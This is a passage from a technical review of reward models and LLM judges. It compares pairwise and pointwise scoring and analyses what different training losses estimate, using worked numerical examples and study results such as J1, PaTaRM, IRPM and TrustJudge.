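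Adding comparisons to LLaVA-Critic's scoring examples raised pair accuracy by 2.5 points but hardly changed the correlation of its scores. Xiong and colleagues conclude that scoring data helps comparison more than comparison data helps scoring, but Kim and colleagues report the opposite for Prometheus 2. LLaVA-Critic had nearly twice as many scoring examples as comparisons, while Prometheus 2 had twice as many comparisons as scoring examples. In each case the more plentiful kind of data helped the other task more, so the disagreement may come from the amounts of data rather than a difference between the kinds of label.

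UnifiedReward, which judges both images and videos, was trained on about 148,000 ratings and 88,000 preference pairs. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) does not report both modes' accuracy on the same pairs. It reports 70.9% accuracy, with ties left out, on the images in GenAI-Bench, a set of human comparisons of generated images and videos, but does not state whether the model compared the images or scored them separately.

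Their nearest evidence comes from using the model to choose training data for SDXL, an image generator. For every prompt, the full method takes ten images and compares them in five pairs, which gives five winners and five losers. The model then scores all ten separately. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser become a preference pair for DPO. Wang and colleagues also tried each mode alone and measured the resulting images with PickScore, another reward model:

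| How the preference pairs were chosen | PickScore of the trained generator |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 57.8 |
| At random | 58.3 |
| Separate scores only | 60.9 |
| Comparisons only | 62.9 |
| Comparisons, then scores | 68.3 |

Choosing pairs by comparisons worked better than choosing them by scores, and using both worked much better than either alone. Two other image reward models, HPSv2 and ImageReward, ranked the four ways of choosing pairs in the same order. Both rated the version trained on random pairs below the untrained generator, and HPSv2 also rated the scores-only version slightly below it. This is indirect evidence about accuracy, because the result also depends on a round of DPO training and on the errors of the measuring models. Still, it suggests that the two modes make partly different mistakes, since adding scores would have gained little if they merely repeated what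 the comparisons had found.

Later versions of UnifiedReward would allow a cleaner test. CodeGoat24's *WorldReward* lists UnifiedReward 2.0 models built on several Qwen base models as separate families. Hugging Face's *UnifiedReward 7b* page describes a related model for image editing that can choose between two edits, score both in one query or score one alone. Running all three queries on the same human-labelled pairs would separate the effect of seeing the other edit from the effect of giving a score instead of a choice.

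### J1: two judges from the same preferences

Whitehouse and colleagues trained separate pairwise and pointwise judges, called J1, on the same 22,000 synthetic preference pairs, without any ratings. About 17,000 pairs come from ordinary user requests, and a language model wrote the worse answer in response to a distorted version of the request. The other 5,000 are mathematics problems in which the worse answer reaches a wrong result.

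The researchers trained the pointwise judge by splitting each pair into two queries. The judge reasoned about one answer at a time and gave it a score from 0 to 10. Both judgements received a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scored higher. The pairwise judge read both answers together and received its reward for choosing the better one. The researchers trained both judges with the same reinforcement learning method and from the same base models, which had 8 and 70 billion parameters.

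The test sets were JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. In the table, "right" means a pairwise judge was right in both orders, and "undecided" means its two verdicts conflicted. For a pointwise judge, undecided pairs are ties. The half-credit column counts each undecided pair as half right, which for a pairwise judge gives its average accuracy over the two orders.

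| Judge | Test | Right | Undecided | Accuracy with half credit | Accuracy on decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise | PPE | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 8B pointwise | PPE | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| 8B pairwise | JudgeBench | 45.4 | 26.0 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| 8B pointwise | JudgeBench | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| 70B pairwise | PPE | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| 70B pointwise | PPE | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 | 75.3 |
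| 70B pairwise | JudgeBench | 60.0 | 20.6 | 70.8 | 75.6 |
| 70B pointwise | JudgeBench | 60.0 | 16.6 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

The last column is the share of pairs a judge gets right divided by the share it decides. For the larger pairwise judge on PPE, this is 61.2% divided by 78.1%, or 78.4%.

Pointwise mode scores higher in three of the four comparisons and ties in the other when only the pairs that a judge gets right are counted. Whitehouse and colleagues emphasise this measure, which matters to a user who needs a definite verdict. But it favours pointwise mode, since a pairwise judge has to pass two trials. With half credit, the modes are within a point of each other on PPE. On JudgeBench, pointwise mode leads by about 3 points at 8 billion parameters and trails by about 2.5 at 70 billion. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs here, so a gap of 2.5 points is about nine pairs.

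The modes differ more in how often they decide than in how accurate they are when they do. On PPE, the larger pointwise judge orders 65.0% of pairs correctly and 21.3% wrongly, while the pairwise judge orders 61.2% correctly and about 17% wrongly. The pairwise judge makes fewer errors because it leaves more pairs undecided, and those are probably the harder ones. Its higher accuracy on the pairs it decides is therefore not evidence that it judges any given pair better.

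Training can reduce the conflicts without improving accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge in the table was rewarded in training only when its verdicts were correct in both orders, and it had conflicts on 28.7% of PPE pairs. A version that also saw both orders, but was rewarded for each correct verdict, had conflicts on 36.8%. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders was slightly higher, at 58.8 compared with 58.3 for the judge in the table.

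The two modes used roughly comparable amounts of computation. During training, most pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning per judgement, and the pointwise judge at 300 to 400. Judging a pair therefore takes about 1,000 tokens in pairwise mode with both orders, 600 to 800 in pointwise mode, and 500 in pairwise mode with one order. Sampling more judgements reduced the number of undecided pairs in both modes.

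Whitehouse and colleagues found larger score gaps between better and worse answers with the J1 judge that reads both answers and scores each than with the pointwise judge. They attribute the difference to seeing the two answers side by side. Larger gaps produce fewer ties, but they don't make the ranking more accurate.

### Comparators and prompted judges

*ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for comparison. With the same image backbone and training on preferences, a comparator that read two outputs together reached 95% accuracy, while a model that scored them one at a time reached 91%. But Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between comparators and pointwise scalar models for text, so the advantage may depend on the task. A model can directly match corresponding parts of two images of similar scenes, whereas two good written answers may have little structure in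 common.

The Pairwise Justifier scored below a scalar-head model trained on the same preferences. This result is weaker evidence against pairwise comparison, because the two models also differed in their output layer and training loss.

*WorldReasonBench* (2026) compares prompted judges. With ties excluded, its best pairwise judge agreed with people on 74.35% of pairs, more than any pointwise variant did. The pointwise scores still tracked human ratings. Both findings can hold because scores can separate good outputs from bad ones across a whole collection but fail to order two outputs of similar quality. Excluding ties also removes some of the pairs on which a forced choice would be least reliable.

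### When comparison makes a judge easier to mislead

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used prompted language models as judges and tested how they respond when an answer gains features that judges favor but that don't make it better. These features reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of preferences derived from separate scores.

Pairwise mode can detect small differences between responses, which helps when those differences matter but hurts when they are irrelevant. Suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue are equally correct, and someone rewrites one in a more confident tone. A model comparing the two will detect the difference in tone, because little else separates them. A model scoring the rewritten explanation alone may give it the same score as before, since the physics hasn't changed.

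A coarse scale also helps pointwise mode resist misleading features. If a confident tone adds 0.3 points and the judge gives whole-number scores, most scores will stay the same. Some of the resistance may therefore come from the same coarseness that produces ties, and a finer readout could reduce it. The test also used answers designed to mislead, so the 35% figure does not estimate how often pairwise judges err on ordinary answers. It is still a concern for reinforcement learning, where training rewards a policy for finding such features.

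CE-RM, the pointwise model by Hu and colleagues, scores answers separately but performs competitively with generative models that compare answers directly, so separate scoring need not be less accurate. Its shared rubric may supply some of the information that a model would otherwise get from seeing a second answer. But CE-RM and these models also differ in base model, training data and number of samples, so its results don't isolate the effect of the inference mode.

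### Why RewardBench 2 does not suit pairwise models

A typical RewardBench 2 item has four answers, one of which is correct. A pointwise model scores each answer in a separate query and picks the highest, so it needs four queries. A pairwise model needs six queries to compare every pair, or twelve to compare them in both orders, and it also needs a rule for choosing a winner from the verdicts. A knockout, a win count and a Bradley-Terry fit may pick different answers even with the same judge, so the benchmark score depends partly on the rule.

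Two models with the same pair accuracy can also score differently on this benchmark because their errors accumulate differently. If a pairwise judge prefers the correct answer to each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it prefers the correct answer in all three pairings on 73% of prompts (0.9³). A pointwise model with the same pair accuracy would do so on about 78% of prompts if its scores had normally distributed errors of equal size and the three wrong answers were equally bad. Its rate is higher because it uses one score for the correct answer in all three comparisons, so its mistakes tend to fall on the same prompts.

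Pairwise queries are even less suited to the section where prompts have several valid answers. If the prompt asks for a prime number below 10, then 2 and 7 are equally good answers and 9 is wrong. A model that scores answers can give 2 and 7 similar scores and 9 a lower one. A judge that must choose between 2 and 7 has no correct choice, and its verdict doesn't show that they are equally good.

A generative model can read all four answers at once instead of comparing them in pairs, as some did in the tests by Malik and colleagues. This is a third kind of query, and a model's accuracy on it may differ from its accuracy on pairs. In the tests by Huang and colleagues on long answers, choosing among four did better than scoring each answer separately, but those tests don't show how pairwise mode would have done.

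### The evidence side by side

| Study | Training labels | Setting | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Prometheus 2 | scores, and preferences derived from them | one checkpoint, same pairs | pairwise ahead by 0.5 to 13.4 points | pointwise ties count as errors |
| Xiong and colleagues, LLaVA-Critic | scores and preferences | one checkpoint, different measures | correlation 0.314 for scores, accuracy 68.9% for pairs | the measures are not comparable |
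| Wang and colleagues, UnifiedReward | ratings and preferences | choosing training pairs for an image generator | PickScore 62.9 with comparisons, 60.9 with scores, 68.3 with both | indirect measure of accuracy |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, J1 | preferences | separate judges, same bases and pairs | nearly level on PPE with half credit, mixed on JudgeBench | few JudgeBench pairs |
| *ReinDriveGen* | preferences | comparator and scorer on one image backbone | 95% pairwise, 91% pointwise | a single specialised task |
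| *WorldReasonBench* | none for judging | prompted judges | best pairwise judge 74.35%, above all pointwise variants | ties left out |
| Tripathi and colleagues | none for judging | prompted judges, misleading features added | about 35% of pairwise and 9% of pointwise preferences reversed | answers designed to mislead |
| Hu and colleagues, CE-RM | preferences | pointwise model against pairwise ones | competitive accuracy | different bases, data and sampling |

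## Why the output can depart from the training objective

A reward model can fit its training labels perfectly and still return a score or verdict that misleads its user. The loss may train the model to estimate one property of people's judgements when the user needs another. The model may be unable to represent those judgements, or the user may query it in a way that training did not cover.

### What each loss estimates

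People often disagree about an answer, so its ratings form a distribution. Suppose a model trained on unlimited data to the lowest possible loss scores two new answers to a physics question, A and B. Every annotator rates A a 3. B relies on calculus. The 60% of annotators who can follow it rate it a 4, and the other 40% rate it a 0.

If a regression model predicts a score s for B, its expected squared error is

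0.6 (4 − s)² + 0.4 s²,

which is lowest at the mean rating, s = 2.4. Some developers use the absolute error instead, the plain distance between the prediction and the rating. For scores between 0 and 4, its expected value is

0.6 (4 − s) + 0.4 s = 2.4 − 0.2 s,

which keeps falling until s reaches 4, the median rating. So two regression models that learn from the same ratings can rank the answers differently. One gives A the higher score, 3.0 against 2.4, and the other gives B the higher score, 4 against 3.

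A generative model trained to write ratings as text usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rating in the data. For B the expected loss is −0.6 log q(4) − 0.4 log q(0), where q is the model's probability for each digit. The loss is lowest when q(4) = 0.6 and q(0) = 0.4, so the model learns the whole distribution. The ranking then depends on the readout, because B scores higher by the most likely digit but lower by the mean.

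For the Bradley-Terry loss, suppose each annotator prefers the answer that he or she would rate higher. B then wins 60% of comparisons. If d is B's score minus A's, the expected loss is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap d is σ(d) − 0.6, so the minimum is where σ(d) = 0.6, at d = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405, which is the log-odds that B wins. The minimum is at a finite gap because the annotators disagree. With a single label for the pair, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

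The scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, gives a different result. B wins narrowly, 4 against 3, but loses heavily, 0 against 3. If annotators mark the wins as strength 1 and the losses as strength 3, and each verdict enters training separately, the gap that minimizes the loss is log(0.6 × 1 / (0.4 × 3)) = −0.693, so A scores higher.

| Training loss | What a perfect fit gives | A | B | Higher |
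|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean rating | 3.0 | 2.4 | A |
| Absolute error | median rating | 3 | 4 | B |
| Cross-entropy on digits | whole distribution | 3 always | 4 (60%), 0 (40%) | depends on the readout |
| Bradley-Terry | log-odds of winning | 0 | 0.405 | B |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | log-odds weighted by strength | 0 | −0.693 | A |

(The Bradley-Terry rows set A's score to zero, because only the gap has a meaning.)

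These rankings are all valid. A has the higher average rating, but more people prefer B. A developer who wants to avoid useless answers would probably choose A, and one who wants to win head-to-head votes would choose B. The mean also depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. If the lowest label here counted as 2 instead of 0, B's mean would be 3.2, higher than A's, while its win rate would stay at 60%.

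When ratings and preferences lead to different estimates, SMORM can represent both because one of its heads predicts ratings and the other predicts preferences. A scalar-head model trained on ratings and then on preferences has only one score per answer. The second stage moves that score from the rating-based estimate towards the preference-based one, and the final score may match neither.

Combining votes before training also changes the estimate. If a developer asks five annotators about each pair and keeps only the majority choice, B wins 68.3% of the time and the fitted gap grows from 0.405 to 0.766. HelpSteer2-Preference combines several judgements per pair, so the probabilities from a model trained on it don't directly predict the share of individuals who would choose an answer.

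### One score per answer

A Bradley-Terry score gap equals the log-odds of winning only if one score per answer can account for all the win rates. Suppose people prefer P to Q 60% of the time, and Q to R 60% of the time. The model adds the log-odds of these two comparisons, so it must predict that P beats R 69.2% of the time. If people actually choose P over R 95% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates. With equal numbers of each pair, the best fit predicts 70%, 70% and 85%.

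The order is still right, but all the probabilities are wrong, and more data of the same kind won't correct them. The scores also depend on which pairs the dataset contains. Without any comparisons of P and R, the same model would fit the two 60% rates exactly and underestimate P's advantage over R even more.

When preferences form a cycle, pointwise scores can't reproduce even their order. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per pair, while a comparator that reads both answers could reach 0.611. The same limit applies when people's judgment of an answer depends on which answer it is compared with, because a pointwise model gives an answer the same score in every pairing.

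Real datasets also contain far fewer comparisons than these examples assume. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025; the published version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. The Arena ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million votes, over 26,000 per chatbot. A reward-model dataset typically compares each answer only once. One vote is not enough to estimate a win rate, so the network has to infer it from similar answers elsewhere in the data.

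Sun and colleagues prove that a network's score gaps approach the true gaps as the training data grow, provided the true reward varies smoothly enough with the text's numerical representation. The error bound contains the factor 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that one answer beats the other. This factor is about 4 when p is 60% and about 101 when p is 99%. Score gaps are therefore least reliable between answers of very different quality, and the researchers recommend comparing answers that are fairly close.

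### When the right order is enough

Many uses don't need accurate probabilities. For best-of-N selection, Sun and colleagues argue, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. They call this order consistency and define it by the condition

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

for any two distinct prompt-answer combinations, where r̂ is the model's score and r is the true reward. A model meets the condition if its score is any strictly increasing function of the true reward. True rewards of 1, 2 and 3 could become scores of 1, 10 and 1,000. The implied win probabilities would be wrong, but the same answer would come out on top.

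Developers therefore don't have to use the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers instead propose an ordinary classifier that reads one answer at a time and predicts whether annotators chose or rejected it. A perfectly fitted classifier would estimate how often annotators prefer an answer to the ones it is compared with in the dataset. These estimates rank a prompt's answers correctly if those answers were compared against similar alternatives, but an answer compared only with weak ones would get too high a score.

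The argument depends on the assumption that annotators are more likely than not to choose the answer with the higher true reward. In the calculus example, this is false if the true reward is the mean rating, because annotators choose the answer with the lower mean 60% of the time. It is true if the true reward is the chance of winning. Correct ordering is therefore enough only after a developer has decided which quantity determines the order.

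The formal guarantee is also weak at realistic noise levels. If a model agrees with 99.75% of the labels, and annotators identify the truly better answer at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least 75% of pairs correctly. Human labels are usually much noisier than in this example. The model may perform far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

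Ranking the answers correctly is also not enough when a calculation averages rewards. Suppose one policy always writes an answer with a reward of 2, and another writes answers with rewards of 1 and 2.8 equally often. Their average rewards are 2 and 1.9. Replacing every reward r with e^r keeps the answers in the same order, but the averages become 7.39 and 9.58, so the second policy now has the higher average.

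Pair accuracy measures order alone, while the training loss also measures the size of each gap. A lower loss can therefore accompany a lower accuracy. Consider two models on the same two labelled pairs:

| Model | Gap on pair 1 | Gap on pair 2 | Average Bradley-Terry loss | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 100% |
| N | 3.0 | −0.1 | 0.396 | 50% |

N has the lower loss because its large gap on the first pair outweighs its small error on the second. A developer who chooses the saved version of a model with the lowest loss could keep N, even if the model's only purpose is to rank answers. Regression has the same problem, since predictions close to the ratings can still put answers in the wrong order.

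### Queries outside the training format

A mismatch can also arise when a user queries a model in a mode that its training did not cover. In the most direct test, Jian and colleagues took PaTaRM, their generative model for scoring single answers, and gave it a prompt that asks for a choice between two. These are its RewardBench scores:

| Base model | Pointwise mode | Pairwise mode |
|---|---|---|
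| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.2 | 89.7 |

Jian and colleagues describe PaTaRM's training as purely pointwise, but the model did better at pairwise comparison than at pointwise scoring. The larger version also scored higher than the specialised pairwise judges of similar size that they tested. The skills a model needs to score an answer, such as noticing an error or an ignored instruction, seem to carry over to comparison. The base model could probably compare answers before any reward-model training. Ties may account for part of the gap between the two modes if the pointwise test gives no credit when two answers receive the same score. The researchers also report building fine-tuning examples in both formats, so the model may have had some practice with comparison.

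A reward model can also perform poorly on queries unlike those it was trained on. Image reward models usually learn from pairs of images for one prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reverses this by pairing one image with two prompts, only one of which describes it correctly. HPSv3, trained on more than a million ordinary preference pairs, gave the correct prompt the higher score 76.5% of the time on average. The vision-language model it was built from reached 89.4% when the score was its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the image was a good picture of the prompt. HPSv3 scored below this base model on seven of the eight tests, although it was 10 points better at predicting which of two images people prefer.

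According to the paper, preference training eroded the base model's visual reasoning. In ordinary pairs, the better image often looks nicer too, so a model can pick the winner without checking every object in the prompt. Another explanation is that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores for each prompt, and here the prompts differ. Both effects could lower HPSv3's accuracy, and the paper's remedy of training on a mixture of same-prompt and same-image pairs addresses both.

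The same paper also tried to keep the base model's own readout by applying the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the probability of "Yes". The resulting model preserved much more visual reasoning, but predicted people's preferences about 2 points less accurately than a model with a new scalar head. The paper attributes the shortfall to limited capacity to fit preferences. Part of that limit comes from the formula, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and σ(1) is 0.731. Even a clear winner can't get a predicted win rate above 73.1%, and the loss on its pair can't fall below 0.313. Using the log-odds of "Yes" instead would remove this cap without changing how the model ranks images.

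### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

Training a model on both tasks doesn't guarantee consistent results, because the two losses apply to separate queries. *TrustJudge* measures how often a judge's scores disagree with its comparisons. It counts a pair as a conflict in three cases:

- the judge prefers the answer with the lower score;
- the scores differ but the comparison is a tie;
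- the scores are equal but the comparison has a winner.

By this definition, the human labels for the sky answers conflict too, so a conflict is not always an error.

TrustJudge changes how users read a judge's output and leaves its weights alone. To score an answer, it asks the judge for a number on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of five. It takes the mean over the probabilities of the score tokens, after making them add up to 1, and converts the result back to the original scale. To compare two answers, it queries the judge in both orders and adds up the probabilities for each outcome. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities for two answers, X and Y:

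| Order | X wins | Y wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Y first | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The usual method takes the most likely outcome in each order, which gives one vote for X and one for Y, and records a tie. TrustJudge chooses X because X has the largest sum. Another version of TrustJudge keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text.

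As printed, the scoring formula applies the exponential function to the token probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 100, an answer with all its probability on 80 would then get 51.0, and one with all its probability on 20 would get 50.0. The surrounding text, however, describes the inputs as logits, the unnormalised numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. With logits, the formula gives the probability-weighted mean of the scores.

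The researchers prompted general-purpose language models to act as judges and tested them on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena Hard. The middle column below gives results for the readout from G-Eval, an earlier method that also weights each score by its probability but doesn't make the probabilities add up to 1.

| Prompted judge | Conflicts with one written score | G-Eval readout | TrustJudge |
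|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, TrustJudge cuts the conflict rate by 8.43 percentage points, from 23.32% to 14.89%. The G-Eval readout already cuts it by 7.55 points, so most of the improvement comes from using the score probabilities at all. Much of it is probably due to breaking ties, because equal scores conflict with every comparison that has a winner.

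Fewer conflicts between scores and comparisons don't necessarily mean better judgements, since a judge that always favours the longer answer in both modes has no conflicts. *TrustJudge* also checks accuracy by comparing which method's score is closer to a reference score. On the five-point scale, its method beat the single written score in 51.8% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 45.4% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The method made scores and comparisons agree more often but didn't clearly make the scores more accurate.

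The calculus example shows why some conflicts should remain. A judge that models the rating distributions correctly gives A the higher mean but chooses B when asked which answer more people prefer. Both outputs are correct, but they count as a conflict. Reading the most likely digit would remove the conflict by giving B a 4 and A a 3, but it would also ignore the 40% of annotators who found B useless. A user who wants scores to predict comparisons could instead calculate the probability that a rating drawn for B exceeds one drawn for A, which is 0.6 here.

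These conflict rates come from prompted judges, so they don't show how often a reward model trained on both ratings and preferences would give conflicting outputs. Training for another purpose can make conflicts more common. With one written score, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, had conflicts on 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

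### Rewarding the score that users will read

Developers can also reduce the mismatch during training by rewarding a generative model for the same kind of score that users will read. PaTaRM, IRPM and the image reward model by Bai and colleagues all do this with preference pairs. Each method shows the model one output at a time and samples several written judgements of the preferred output and several of the rejected one. It then compares the scores across the two groups.

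The simplest reward for a judgement of the preferred output is the average Bradley-Terry probability that its score exceeds the other group's scores. Both *IRPM* and Bai and colleagues tried a version of this soft reward and found that it drove scores towards the extremes, and in *IRPM* training collapsed.

Bai and colleagues explain that the reward keeps growing with the gap between the scores, even after their order is right. *IRPM* also attributes the widening gap to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Two judgements with rewards of 0.97 and 0.99 therefore produce updates as large as two with rewards of 0 and 1, so tiny differences in reward keep pushing the scores apart.

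The soft reward also differs from the Bradley-Terry loss in a way that matters when people disagree, because it averages the probability itself instead of its logarithm. In the calculus example, with fixed scores and a gap of d in B's favour, the expected reward is

0.6 σ(d) + 0.4 σ(−d) = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(d).

This keeps rising as the score gap d grows, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss has its minimum at d = 0.405. Without the logarithm, the model therefore no longer estimates how large the majority is. The best result comes from separating the scores as far as the scale allows, even though 40% of people prefer the other answer.

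All three methods replace the soft reward with one that depends on whether a score clears a threshold. Suppose the judgements of the rejected output give it 5, 6 and 7, a mean of 6, and the judgements of the preferred output give it 6, 7 and 9. The table shows the rewards for those last three judgements, with a required margin of 1 for IRPM and 0.5 for the method of Bai and colleagues:

| Score | Soft reward | PaTaRM | IRPM | Bai and colleagues |
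|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.500 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.704 | 1.2 | −1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.938 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the 9 to a 10 would increase the soft reward to 0.976 and leave the other three unchanged. The threshold rewards stop encouraging larger gaps at some point, but they don't make the gap match the log-odds of people's preferences. In the calculus example, they favour any sufficiently large lead for B, whether 60% or 95% of people prefer B.

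#### PaTaRM

PaTaRM gives a reward of 1.2 when a score is on the correct side of the other group's mean by up to two points, and 1.4 when the margin is larger. Badly formatted judgements receive a penalty of 0.5 or 1. Jian and colleagues also tried a constant reward of 1.3 for any margin, but the 8-billion-parameter model's performance collapsed late in training. They attribute the collapse to the constant reward, which they say encourages fragile, narrow margins. That explanation can't hold in general, because IRPM and the method of Bai and colleagues use constant rewards above their thresholds and train stably.

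To test the method, the researchers trained scalar-head models with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same preference data:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
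| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

The Bradley-Terry models lead on RewardBench by 2 to 3 points, but PaTaRM leads on RM-Bench by 8 to 9. On the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the Bradley-Terry models do worse than prompted models that had no reward training. This suggests that the Bradley-Terry models learned to rely on style. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because PaTaRM also writes criteria and reasons before it scores, and it first learned from judgements written by a larger language model.

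Jian and colleagues also claim that PaTaRM resists labelling errors. When they flipped half of the preference labels at random, the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then partly recovered. Labels with a 50% error rate contain no information about which answer is better, so PaTaRM's remaining accuracy must come from the base model and the earlier fine-tuning, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The test shows that training on noisy labels degrades PaTaRM's existing ability less than the Bradley-Terry model's, which is useful, but it does not show that PaTaRM can learn from such labels.

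The training reward compares one sampled score with the mean of a group, but in a typical query the user samples one score for each answer and compares the two. Both scores are noisy, so the user can get the wrong order even if the means are right. Averaging several judgements brings the query closer to the training objective. The researchers also note that nothing in the reward makes the written reasons reflect how the model reached its score.

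#### IRPM

The best-performing version of *IRPM* gives a judgement of the preferred answer a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected group's mean by more than a set margin, and −1 otherwise. A judgement of the rejected answer gets 1 if its score is below the preferred group's mean by more than that margin, and −1 otherwise. On the scoring scale of 0 to 10, the margin is 0 for pairs that annotators marked as "better" and 1 for "much better". Training left out pairs with weaker preferences. For the 8-billion-parameter model, including them lowered the average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 74.0 to 70.7, and removing the strength-dependent margin lowered it to 72.9.

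The researchers compared several training methods on the same 32-billion-parameter base and the same 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Bradley-Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Generative, pairwise | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM, pointwise | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

IRPM nearly matches the pairwise judge on average, though it trails by 4.7 points on RM-Bench and leads by 3.5 on JudgeBench. Both generative models outperform the other two, but they also write critiques. HelpSteer3-Preference records preferences and their strength, so the squared-error result doesn't show how well regression on human ratings would have worked.

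IRPM's 32-billion-parameter model still gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs on average, and the evaluation counts each tie as half correct. Averaging eight judgements per answer reduced ties to 0.47% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4. Breaking ties could account for at most 3.9 points of that 4.2-point gain, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong orderings.

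#### Think Before You Score

The model by Bai and colleagues, which scores generated and edited images, comes closest to using both kinds of label. It first learns from about 48,000 examples with criteria, yes-or-no judgements and scores. A larger model wrote these, and human experts checked and adjusted them. The model then learns from about 4,000 preference pairs. In this stage, a judgement receives a reward of 1 if its score differs from the other group's mean score in the right direction by more than a margin, and 0 otherwise. The margin, on normalised scores, is 0 for edited images and 0.05 for generated images.

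These are the accuracies after each stage on two sets of generated images, with ties left out, and one set of edited images:

| Training | GenAI-Bench | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 59.4 | 30.9 |
| Scored examples | 70.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Scored examples, then pairs | 71.2 | 67.9 | 58.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the scored examples. The preference stage adds 1 to 2 points for generation and 5 for editing. The untrained model scores 30.9% on editing, far below the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two images, which suggests that the editing test counts ties as errors. If so, some of the 5-point gain may come from fewer ties.

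The preference pairs may also contain little new human judgement. Bai and colleagues appear to have ranked the images in each pair by the first-stage model's scores. Training on such pairs can make the model's scores more consistent and more clearly separated, but it can't correct the model's systematic errors.

The threshold prevents the preference stage from pushing scores endlessly apart, which helps preserve the ratings learned earlier. But raising all the scores for a prompt by the same amount wouldn't change any of the rewards, so only a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model discourages such a shift. PaTaRM and IRPM have the same weakness, because their rewards also depend only on score differences within a prompt.

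## Comparing scores across different prompts

Developers who filter training data often have to compare answers to different prompts. Suppose the answers are rated as in the LLaVA-Critic example: 4 and 3 for prompt P, and 2 and 1 for prompt Q.

| Answer | Human rating | Model's score | Score after adding 3 for P and −1 for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| P2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Q1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
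| Q2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The model's pair accuracy is again 100%, but if the developer keeps the higher-scoring half of the pool, only the two Q answers remain. Their mean rating is 1.5, when it could have been 3.5. The scores in the last column include a prompt offset that corrects this, which is the same amount added to the score of every output for one prompt.

### Why preference training leaves the offset free

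Let c(x) be any offset that depends only on the prompt x, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) be the new score of output y. For a chosen output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

So neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor pair accuracy depends on c(x). In the example, both columns of scores have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.313 per pair. When Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer2 in June 2024, they concluded from this argument that users can compare Bradley-Terry scores only between responses to the same prompt.

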